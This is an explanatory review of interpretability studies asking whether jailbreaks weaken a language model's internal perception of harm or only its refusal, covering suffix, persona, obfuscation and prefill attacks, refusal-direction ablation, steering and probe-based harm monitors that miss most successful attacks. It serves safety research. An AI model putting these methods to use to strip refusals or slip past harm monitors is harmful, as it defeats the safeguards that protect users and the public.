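# Do jailbreaks change how a language model perceives harm, or only what it does about it?

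## Jailbreaks, refusal and how harm is read inside a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. To build a chat model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that could do damage, such as those for help with fraud or with breaking into a computer. Training the model to refuse these requests is called safety training. A refusal is usually a brief apology or a statement that the model cannot help.

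A jailbreak may work in one of two ways. The altered prompt may cause the model to represent the request as less harmful, so that it doesn't trigger a refusal. Or the model may still represent the request as being as harmful as before, but not refuse it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers who want to tell them apart have to examine the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt. This mostly limits them to models with public weights.

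Five classes of jailbreak come up again and again in this work:

- Optimised suffix: an automated search finds a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that suppresses refusal when it follows the request.
- Persona or template: the request sits, often word for word, inside a role-play or a fixed frame of instructions.
- Persuasive rewriting: the request comes reworded, with an appeal or a justification that makes it sound legitimate.
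- Obfuscation: the request arrives in a code or an unusual format that the model can still decode.
- Prefilled answer: someone who controls the model's input supplies the opening of the reply, and the model continues from there.

Changes to a model's weights can remove refusals too, and researchers count these as jailbreaks, though most of the debate concerns prompts.

A jailbreak is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbroken model gives a harmful answer. A reply does not count as a success just because it contains no refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) scored replies once for stock refusal phrases and once for harmful content, and the two scores sometimes conflicted. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one model with its refusals disabled explained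 that it is round. Another began with a refusal and then gave the harmful material.

### From a request to a row of vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it and adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of module do the adding. Attention, which consists of many heads working in parallel, brings in information from other tokens; a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, the update is

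$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at token $i$ can use only that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change an earlier token's vectors.

Before a harmless request such as "Describe two benefits of going to college" reaches the network, software wraps it in the chat template. The template adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, then a marker after it to close that turn and a few more tokens to open the assistant's turn. The request end is the last token of the request, here "college", and is the earliest point at which attention has had access to every word of the request. The answer start is the run of template tokens from the closing marker to the last token before the reply, where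 the model computes the reply's first word. In the Llama 3 family, that run is five tokens long. These tokens are the same for every request, but their vectors differ from prompt to prompt because attention carries information forward from the request.

### Directions and how to measure along them

Much of this research assumes that networks represent a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. The standard way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set $A$ of prompts with some property and a set $B$ without it, record the residual stream $h^{(l)}(x)$ at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

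$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(l)}(x).$$

What a direction represents depends on the two sets of prompts being contrasted and the token position where it is measured. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. With ordinary test prompts, the two contrasts are nearly the same, because a safety-trained model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the rest. A direction from either contrast could therefore represent harm, refusal or a blend of the two. Separating them requires measurements at different tokens, or prompts that are harmful but answered or harmless but refused. This is how *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction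 distinct from the refusal direction.

Given a direction $r$ and the activation $h$ of a new prompt, two measures are in common use:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_r(h) = h \cdot \hat{r}, \quad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. Projection gives the length of the part of $h$ that lies along $r$. If $h$ doubles in length, its projection doubles but its cosine stays the same, so two groups can report changes of different size from the same activations if one uses cosine similarity and the other uses projection.

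Either number needs a baseline, and Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, built one into the measure. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. Let $r$ be the average harmful-minus-benign difference for the plain requests, and $\delta$ the same difference once a jailbreak surrounds both members of the pair. Their score is, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the denominator away from zero,

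$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

A score near 1 means the contrast between harmful and benign has kept its strength along the original direction, and a score near 0 means little of it remains there. Because both sides of the subtraction include the wrapper, much of its effect on the activations cancels.

### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, here harmfulness, from a model's activations. A probe that works on new prompts shows that the information is there in readable form, but not that the rest of the network uses it. It can also be unclear what the probe has picked up, since harmful requests tend to contain alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilled answers, checked this on a small Qwen model by crossing harmful and harmless content with alarming and neutral wording,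 with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. Harmful prompts without the trigger words still scored 0.98 on the probe, and the model refused all of them. Harmless prompts with alarming words scored only 0.23, but the model refused 59% of them, against 8% of harmless prompts in neutral wording. So this probe tracked harm fairly well, while refusal depended partly on vocabulary. A probe trained on other data would need its own check.

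Interventions get at causes. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream and watch what the model then does:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{r}.$$

If steering along a direction raises refusals, the direction can influence refusal, but that result alone is weak evidence of what the direction represents. A large $\alpha$ may push activations to places where no real prompt would put them, and quite different directions can have the same effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, from safety refusals to replies that ask for missing information. The cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Steering along any of the eleven still raised refusals on harmful and benign prompts together, in almost the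 same way, though the style of the refusals differed.

Ablation takes a direction away:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

If removing the direction eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something along that direction, though the removal may also have disturbed later computation unrelated to the concept. If the behaviour survives, the model may have produced it another way. Joad and colleagues found that refusal partly survived when they removed the direction for safety refusals. The models stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

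In patching, researchers record activations in one run of the model and substitute them into another. Chowdhury and colleagues, for instance, removed part of a role-play frame from a prompt, recorded the states at the start of the answer, and put them into the run with that part included to see whether refusal returned. Because each patched state is one the model produced, not an artificial vector, a changed reply is good evidence that those states carry information that matters for the outcome. But states that restore refusal could represent a judgement of harm, a decision to refuse, or the opening words of an apology, and the changed reply doesn't show which.

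### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi and colleagues applied these tools to refusal. In thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token between the request and the reply. They kept one vector per model. Ablating it had to suppress refusal while leaving the model's output on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal. The chosen vector came from the first template token after the request in the Llama 3 models, and from the last token before the reply in the Qwen and Llama 2 models.

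The single direction controlled refusal on new prompts, though not completely. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction at every layer and token let harmful answers through. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it barely changed most models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, although scores on one test of truthfulness fell consistently. Removal was less effective when Llama 2 7B ran with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model then produced harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt.

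The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that the vector's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 7B, with the direction added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The added vector may have made yoga register as harmful, or it may only have set off a refusal, which the model then completed the way refusals usually go.

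Their jailbreak result is ambiguous in the same way. They appended one optimised suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions alone and for those followed by a random string of the same length, but with the optimised suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. If the direction represents harm, the suffix made the model register the requests as harmless, but if it represents refusal, the model may still have registered the harm. Arditi and colleagues cited a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that such suffixes did not significantly alter a representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues also tested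 only one suffix on one small model.

A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that the single direction was one of many. They used optimisation instead of averaging to search for vectors that steadily raise refusal as more of the vector is added and that, when ablated, remove refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests intact. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions in which directions throughout the cone control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ of perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with no negative weights $\lambda_i$.

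Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms, however. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, which several directions passed: ablating either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the original difference-in-means direction. An optimised suffix could also suppress one of the new directions, so prompts can affect it. The search used the same target replies for every direction, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Even so, a low reading along one refusal direction is not enough to show that refusal as a whole has gone.

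### Two hypotheses and what they predict

One hypothesis is that jailbreaks lower the model's perception of harm. The link that safety training created between recognising harm and refusing is intact, but the harm signal that should trigger a refusal is weak or absent. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) examined this as a possible common mechanism behind different types of jailbreak. The rival hypothesis is that the model still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, because the jailbreak has suppressed the refusal signal or because something else in the prompt has outweighed it.

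Both accounts predict a weak refusal signal at the start of the answer, at least for jailbreaks that act through the prompt. Finding one, as Arditi and colleagues did with their suffix, therefore doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ in what they predict for the harm signal. If jailbreaks make the model perceive less harm, the signal for a successful jailbreak should drop towards the level for harmless requests, and should drop further for prompts that succeed than for similar prompts that fail. If the model still recognises the harm, the signal should stay close to its level for the plain harmful request, whether or not the jailbreak works.

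Interventions should also distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose researchers raise the harm signal in a jailbroken prompt back to its level for the plain request. If the model had lost its perception of harm, refusal should return. If recognition had survived, little should happen because the signal had hardly dropped, and only repairing the refusal signal or its link to harm should help. The hypotheses also lead to different predictions about how the model will reply when asked whether the jailbroken request is harmful. A monitor that watches the harm signal would catch jailbreaks only if recognition survives. A third view is that different classes of jailbreak do different things, in which case each hypothesis is right about some of them.

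The following example uses invented numbers. The harm signal is on one axis and the refusal signal is on the other, both scaled so that the average harmless request scores 0 and the average plain harmful request, which the model refuses, scores 1. If a jailbroken version of a harmful request gets a harmful answer, the request's readings could fall in any of four cells.

| Harm signal (invented) | Refusal signal (invented) | What it would mean for a successful jailbreak |
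|---|---|---|
| High, 0.9 | Low, 0.1 | The model still registers the harm, and refusal has failed separately |
| Low, 0.1 | Low, 0.1 | The request no longer registers as harmful, and no refusal follows |
| High, 0.9 | High, 0.9 | Both signals are intact where the researchers measured, so whatever defeated refusal acts elsewhere or later |
| Low, 0.1 | High, 0.9 | Something other than registered harm drives the refusal signal, and that signal does not control the reply |

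The cell with both signals low fits the lost-perception hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a jailbreak could suppress the harm and refusal signals independently. Only an intervention can show whether the drop in the harm signal causes the missing refusal or merely accompanies it.

Both signals can be high in a successful jailbreak, and with prefilled answers the architecture guarantees it. The supplied opening comes after the template tokens, and later text cannot alter earlier vectors, so the readings at the end of the request and the start of the answer are identical to those for the plain request. Any change caused by the prefilled opening has to appear at later tokens. A low harm signal with a high refusal signal is familiar from harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. In a successful jailbreak, it would suggest that the refusal axis misses part of the mechanism, which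 is plausible because researchers have found several refusal directions. Real readings also fall between high and low. A harm signal of 0.5 would show that perception has weakened, but not that it has weakened enough to explain the reply. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plotted real jailbreaks on a plane of this kind.

### The behavioural account of 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Its account already included both possibilities, that jailbreaks change how a model perceives harm and that they change only what it does about it, although it used no internal measurements. The paper tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety testing, and then ran the strongest three on 317 further prompts.

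Wei and colleagues call one explanation for jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One such attack drew on-topic answers from GPT-4 on 25% of the 32 prompts, and none when the researchers inverted its instructions. This explanation is consistent with the model still recognising the harm, because a strong pull towards compliance would be enough to make it answer.

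The other failure Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more from its original training text than safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form in which it has never learned to refuse. Obfuscation is the clearest case. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the prompts in one common encoding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not reliably decode it, mostly produced replies that were neither refusals nor answers. In such cases, they wrote, the model responds "without safety considerations". A model that understands the decoded request may fail to perceive its harm, or it may register the harm but not have learned to refuse requests in that format.

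A model can also refuse a harmless request. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role-play, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same frames, so its refusals there are not evidence that it registered any harm. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because they had no access to weights or activations. The most effective attack on GPT-4, which drew on-topic answers to 94% of the 32 prompts, combined methods from both families, so a single jailbreak may work through both failures at once.

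## The case that jailbreaks lower the model's perception of harm

Wei and colleagues could examine only the models' replies. Ball and colleagues tested most of the same jailbreaks on models with public weights, so they could compare the activations for a request with and without the jailbreak. Zou and colleagues had reported evidence in 2023 that jailbroken models still perceive harm, but it came from only two kinds of jailbreak on one open chat model, Vicuna. Ball and colleagues suspected that other kinds do change what a model perceives. They posted the study in 2024 and published it in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

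The idea is attractive partly because a single mechanism would explain very different jailbreaks. A string of gibberish and a role-play have almost nothing in common as text, yet both get answers to the same requests, and both may work by making the model perceive the request as less harmful. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, count this idea as part of the prevailing view of how jailbreaks work.

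### A shift that different jailbreaks share

Ball and colleagues assembled 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including personas, fixed templates, rules about style or format, and optimised suffixes. They left out attacks that need a full encoding or several turns of conversation, so the set contains little obfuscation. Many of the jailbreaks work on four of the seven models tested: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Most fail on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each of the four susceptible models, the main analysis covers the 12 to 14 types that worked.

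For each type of jailbreak, the researchers built a jailbreak vector, the difference between the model's mean activations on 282 requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. They took the activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer.

The vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the jailbreaks work in related ways. In the four susceptible models, the mean cosine similarity between jailbreak vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Transformer activations sometimes cluster regardless of the prompt, which could make any two vectors look alike, so Ball and colleagues compared the jailbreak vectors with two controls. One came from translating requests into Italian, which seldom worked as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those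 vectors were to each other, though the gap was narrower on MPT.

Similar vectors might still have different effects, so the researchers tested them by steering. They took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and, at every token, subtracted vectors built from the same type or from other types. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and included a random one as a control. On the four susceptible models, subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced the average success rate from 100% to between 0 and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting the random vector reduced it to between 57 and 71%. On the Llama models, which had fewer successful jailbreaks to test, the rates were 0 to 18% with jailbreak vectors and 57 to 85% with random ones.

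The vector from optimised suffixes came entirely from unreadable strings, but subtracting it stopped every jailbreak that had succeeded in the test on both Vicuna models and on Qwen, including personas and templates written in ordinary prose. When the researchers instead added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, the model complied with 34 to 83% of them, compared with 3% for a random vector.

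Subtracting the vectors restored refusal most completely in Qwen, and it also lowered Qwen's score on a standard test of knowledge by 16 percentage points. Some of those refusals may come from a general disturbance of the model. But the drop was under 3 points for the Vicuna models and MPT, where the vectors also transferred well.

### The harm signal at the end of the instruction

A shared shift could reflect either a loss of perceived harm or a suppression of refusal. To tell these apart, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping the sentence structure and most of the words, then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless requests from the mean for the harmful ones at the last token of the instruction. In every susceptible model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors had a clearly negative cosine similarity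 with this direction, meaning that adding a jailbreak moved the activations away from harmfulness.

They then measured cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at each token, from 20 tokens before the end of the instruction to 20 tokens after it. For plain harmful requests, the similarity rose steeply as the instruction ended and tended to fall during the answer. On Vicuna 13B, the similarity at the end of the instruction was lower for every type of jailbreak plotted than for plain harmful requests. The other models showed similar reductions, which were smallest in MPT.

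This direction may not measure what its name implies. Ball and colleagues validated it by adding it to harmless questions, which the models then refused, but a pure refusal direction would also have passed that check. Because Arditi and colleagues had linked the tokens at the end of the instruction to refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. They still found the drop, though it was smaller in every model except MPT. Later studies disagree about which token to read for this purpose.

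The measurements also cover only successful jailbreaks. These have a lower harm signal than plain requests, but failed ones might too. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, had already compared the two. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, reduced them to two dimensions, and located the centres of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then measured how far jailbreak prompts had moved from the harmful centre towards the harmless one. On Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests lay 85 units from the harmless centre. Requests with optimised suffixes lay 73 units away when the jailbreak failed and 46 when it succeeded. Successes were closer than failures for all three attacks on all three Llama models, although some attacks produced very few successes, in one case a single prompt. On Gemma 7B, which hardly separated harmful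 from harmless prompts, the order reversed for one attack. Prompts optimised to move further towards the harmless centre often had a higher success rate, but not on every model.

### Removing harm from the jailbreak vector

Ball and colleagues went on to test how much of the repair by steering depends on harm. They took each jailbreak vector $v_j$ and the harmfulness direction $h$ from the same layer and removed the part of $v_j$ that lies along $h$:

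$$r_j = v_j - \frac{v_j \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h.$$

The remainder $r_j$, which they call the residual vector, is perpendicular to $h$. They then repeated the steering experiment, subtracting $r_j$ instead of $v_j$ from successful jailbreaks, and counted how many still got a harmful answer.

Consider a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, where $h = (1, 0)$ and $v_j = (-3, 4)$. The jailbreak moves the activations 3 units away from harmfulness and 4 units in a perpendicular direction. Subtracting $v_j$ reverses both changes. Subtracting the residual vector, $(0, 4)$, reverses only the second and leaves the harm signal reduced. If refusal depends on restoring the harm signal, subtracting the residual vector should be much worse at restoring refusal than subtracting the full one.

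| Model | Success left by full vector | Success left by residual vector | Success left by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 19% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 35% | 57% |

The residual figure for Llama 3 8B is the average of the results for individual vectors. The 35% in the paper's summary looks like a copying error because it matches the figure for Llama 3.2 3B to two decimal places.

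On Vicuna 13B, adding a random vector stopped about a third of the jailbreaks. The full vector beat this baseline by 64 percentage points and the residual vector beat it by 18, so removing the harmfulness direction eliminated roughly 70% of the full vector's advantage over the random one. The loss was similar on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B, about 50% on Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B, and about 20% on Llama 3 8B.

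Projecting out the harmfulness direction changed almost nothing on MPT, which is expected because the earlier measurement found little of that direction in MPT's jailbreak vectors. Yet these jailbreaks worked, several of them on more than three quarters of requests. Either they work in some other way, or the direction is a poor measure of harm in MPT. A published example gives some support to the second possibility, though one example per model is weak evidence. When researchers added the direction to a harmless question, the other three susceptible models declined to answer, while MPT expressed a reservation and then answered.

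Individual residual vectors also varied widely in how well they stopped jailbreaks, leaving 10 to 71% working on Vicuna 13B. On Llama 3 8B, the vector from a strong combined attack still stopped every jailbreak after the harmfulness direction was removed from it. The jailbreak vectors remained nearly as similar to one another after the projection as before, so they must share something besides a reduction in perceived harm, at least as this direction measures it. Suppressed refusal is an obvious candidate.

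Ball and colleagues concluded that reduced perception of harm is a central and widely shared mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one. Their test supports the claim that restoring the harm component is responsible for much of the return of refusal. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model complied because it had lost that component. Adding the same direction makes models refuse questions about gardening, so it might also override a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that the test could also understate the role of harm, because a single direction may not capture all of a model's representation of harm, and whatever it misses stays in the residual vector.

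Swain and Dutta came closer to testing the cause, in five newer and mostly smaller models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used transcoders, which are trained to approximate an MLP's output using a very large number of features, nearly all inactive on any one prompt. They looked for features that fired more on refused requests than on benign ones and whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Removing one such feature did this in up to 82.5% of trials. They then had an attacker model rewrite refused requests until the rewrites succeeded. On the rewritten prompts, other features inhibited the most important of these safety features two to four times as strongly as before, and the safety features' activation fell by up to 80%.

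In a further experiment, Swain and Dutta used no jailbreak. They left the refused prompts unchanged and strengthened the features that inhibit the safety features. The safety features weakened, and the models complied more often with requests related to them. The same intervention on random features had no such effect. So lowering this signal alone, which also falls under real jailbreaks, can produce compliance. It is unclear whether the signal is recognition of harm, because they selected the features for their effect on refusal. But each feature mattered for related requests, which suggests that it carries some information about content and isn't only a general switch for declining.

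### Probes on seven kinds of attack

Ball and colleagues relied on one direction per model. In *JailbreakScope*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, He, Wang and colleagues trained three types of probe at every layer of five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. One probe was linear, another assigned each prompt to the nearer of two group centres, and the third split the prompts along their main axis of variation. The training data came from 200 harmful requests, each paired with a safe version written by GPT-4. All three probes classified nearly 99% of new prompts correctly from about the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B onwards.

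An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), described the probe as a test of whether a model can correctly distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The published version more carefully describes it as a test of whether someone can tell the two apart from the model's representations. He and colleagues treat the result as an indicator of perception, not as evidence of what the model uses when it refuses.

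The probes read "the last token in each prompt", which for a chat model would normally be the final template token. Another result supports this reading. When He and colleagues translated the late-layer activations at this token into vocabulary, harmful prompts gave words such as "Sorry" and safe prompts gave words such as "Sure". Those are the first words of replies, which the model predicts at the final template token. Activations at a token inside the request would mostly predict the text that follows it in the prompt. The directions of two of the three probes also translated into words of agreement and refusal. A probe may therefore class a prompt as safe because the model perceives it as harmless, or only because the model is about to answer it.

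With that reservation, the attacks differed considerably. The probes classified most of them as safe in about the first ten layers, but the probes approach full accuracy only after that depth. In the later layers of Llama 2 7B, they still classified three attacks as safe: a nested-fiction template, a method that rewrites the request as a document task, and a code-based obfuscation. By the final layers, they classified prompts rewritten by an attacker model, and prompts from one of two methods that evolve templates automatically, as harmful.

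He and colleagues also traced which components push the model towards refusing or agreeing. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributes most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributes most to agreement. The table shows their activity under each attack, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's level for plain harmful requests and the agreement head's level for safe ones.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head | Attack success rate |
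|---|---|---|---|
| Nested-fiction template | 0.10 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Rewriting as a document task | 0.38 | 1.00 | 41% |
| Obfuscation with code | 0.48 | 1.00 | 37% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 30% |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24% |
| Evolved template, first method | 0.76 | 0.02 | 23% |
| Evolved template, second method | 0.28 | 0.07 | 26% |

The three attacks that read as safe at every layer were also the three most successful on this model, as the lost-perception hypothesis predicts. However, this pattern is based on seven attacks, and their success rates ranked differently on Vicuna 7B, where rewriting as a document task was the least successful.

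He et al. concluded that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. Their figures for Llama 2 7B do not fully support this. Two of the attacks, the optimised suffix and the attacker model's rewriting, left the refusal head at full strength and raised the agreement head almost to the level it reaches on safe prompts. In those two cases something seems to have outweighed the refusal signal, which fits better with the hypothesis that jailbreaks change only what the model does about harm.

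The more the heads shifted from refusal towards agreement on a prompt, the higher the probability of "safe" the probe tended to assign to it. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. Part of this correlation was to be expected, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose a word for agreement and a word for refusal, and then picked the heads that contributed most to those words. The correlation connects the probe readings to identifiable parts of the network, but it leaves open whether a change in perceived harm causes the shift in the heads.

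They also found successful attacks whose representations stayed close to those of harmful prompts. In some of these, the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. A reading taken before the first word of the reply could well identify such a prompt as harmful and still fail to predict how the reply ends.

### Why a bigger drop need not mean more success

If jailbreaks work by lowering perceived harm, those that lower it most should succeed most. Ball and colleagues found no clear sign of this relationship. The two types of jailbreak that lowered perceived harm most both place the request among unrelated writing tasks. On Vicuna 13B, one of them succeeded on 79% of requests and the other on only 33%. On Qwen, a persona jailbreak that lowered perceived harm relatively little succeeded on 96%. To explain these results, they turned to mismatched generalisation and competing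 objectives, the two failures that Wei and colleagues had proposed. In either case the model may still register the harm, which gives some support to the rival view that jailbreaks change only what the model does about it.

The hypothesis could still hold if the model refuses whenever the harm signal is above some threshold. Refusal would then depend on where the signal ends up, which the size of the fall predicts poorly because requests start at different levels. For example, if the threshold were 0.6, a signal that starts at 0.7 would need to fall by only a little over 0.1 to avoid a refusal, while one that starts at 0.95 could fall by 0.3 and the model would still refuse.

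In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report data that fit this reply. They put 100 harmful requests into five families of jailbreak wrapper and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 27 harmfully. They also gave each prompt an internal harm score. A randomly chosen successful jailbreak had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Successful jailbreaks had the lower average score in all five families. The fall in score from the plain request to the wrapped one predicted success much less well, at 42%. The few plain requests that the model answered without any jailbreak also tended to have low scores, so some requests seem to start near the point where the model stops refusing.

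Their score, however, comes from a classifier rather than the harmfulness direction. They trained the classifier to separate harmful from safe prompts based on the model's attention to a short probe inserted in the prompt. Like other measures trained this way, it may have learned to detect signs of refusal as well as harm.

A threshold on perceived harm also cannot explain the differences Lin and colleagues recorded between attacks. In all four models in their main comparison, the average failed rewrite from an attacker model was closer to the centre of the harmless prompts than the average successful optimised suffix. On Llama 2 7B the distances were 38 for the rewrites and 46 for the suffixes, so if the suffixes were close enough to succeed, the rewrites should have been too. Some of the failed rewrites may have drawn irrelevant replies, which the researchers counted with refusals, and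 rewriting can dilute the request itself. Even so, closeness to harmless prompts predicts success much better within one kind of attack than between kinds.

Luo and colleagues found that filtering prompts by harm score missed most of the successful attacks. A threshold that blocked about 6% of benign prompts stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% of those that succeeded. However, the jailbreaks did not hide the harm completely. A harmful request outscored a benign one 94% of the time when both were plain, and 80% of the time when both were inside a jailbreak.

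## The case that the model still recognises the harm and only refusal fails

A jailbreak can weaken a harm signal and still leave it strong enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model would then have the information it needs to refuse but fail to act on it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for this view in *Representation Engineering* after an experiment on Vicuna 13B.

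The researchers took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a common test set, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations. They paired harmful instructions with benign ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and found the main direction of the differences. On new instructions, this direction separated harmful from harmless with over 90% accuracy. They then added one of two fixed strings to the instructions, either a short handwritten jailbreak or an optimised suffix. Refusal of harmful instructions fell from 99% to 65% with the handwritten string and to 16% with the suffix, but the direction still separated the two groups with over 90% accuracy.

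They also tried to strengthen the signal by adding the same amount of the direction to every prompt. Refusal of harmful instructions rose to 78% under the handwritten jailbreak and 81% under the suffix, yet Vicuna still followed 95% and 92% of the harmless ones. Adding the same amount to every prompt can separate harmful from harmless this well only if something in the model still distinguishes them. A conditional version, meant to amplify the judgement the model had already made, did slightly better on harmful instructions, at 84% and 83%.

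This evidence covers one model and two strings. Accuracy measures whether the two groups of instructions stay apart, not how strong the harm signal is. Ball and colleagues later found a lower harm signal in the same model under every type of jailbreak they plotted. Both results can be true, because a jailbreak that lowers every reading by the same amount leaves the groups as far apart as before. AdvBench and ShareGPT also differ in style as well as in harm, so the direction may partly reflect how people wrote the instructions.

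The reading also seems to come from the last token before the reply, where a signal of harm is hard to distinguish from a signal that the model is about to refuse. But if the reading reflected only refusal, its accuracy should have dropped when refusals fell to 16%, and it did not.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the start of the answer

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm recognition from refusal by reading the two signals at different tokens. They worked with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and began by deleting the template tokens that normally follow the request. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They inferred that the models may not form a refusal until they reach the template tokens. If so, the activations at the end of the request might represent something other than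 refusal.

That inference is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the template also marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the deletion on 18 models and had a language model judge the replies. Refusals fell mainly because the replies stopped making sense, and compliance did not rise.

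Zhao and colleagues next looked at harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At each layer, they averaged the activations of correctly refused harmful requests to get a harmful centre, and those of correctly answered harmless requests to get a harmless centre. They then checked which centre the mishandled requests were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered should be closer to the harmful centre if the activations at a token reflect harm, and closer to the harmless centre if they reflect refusal, because the model answered those harmless requests too.

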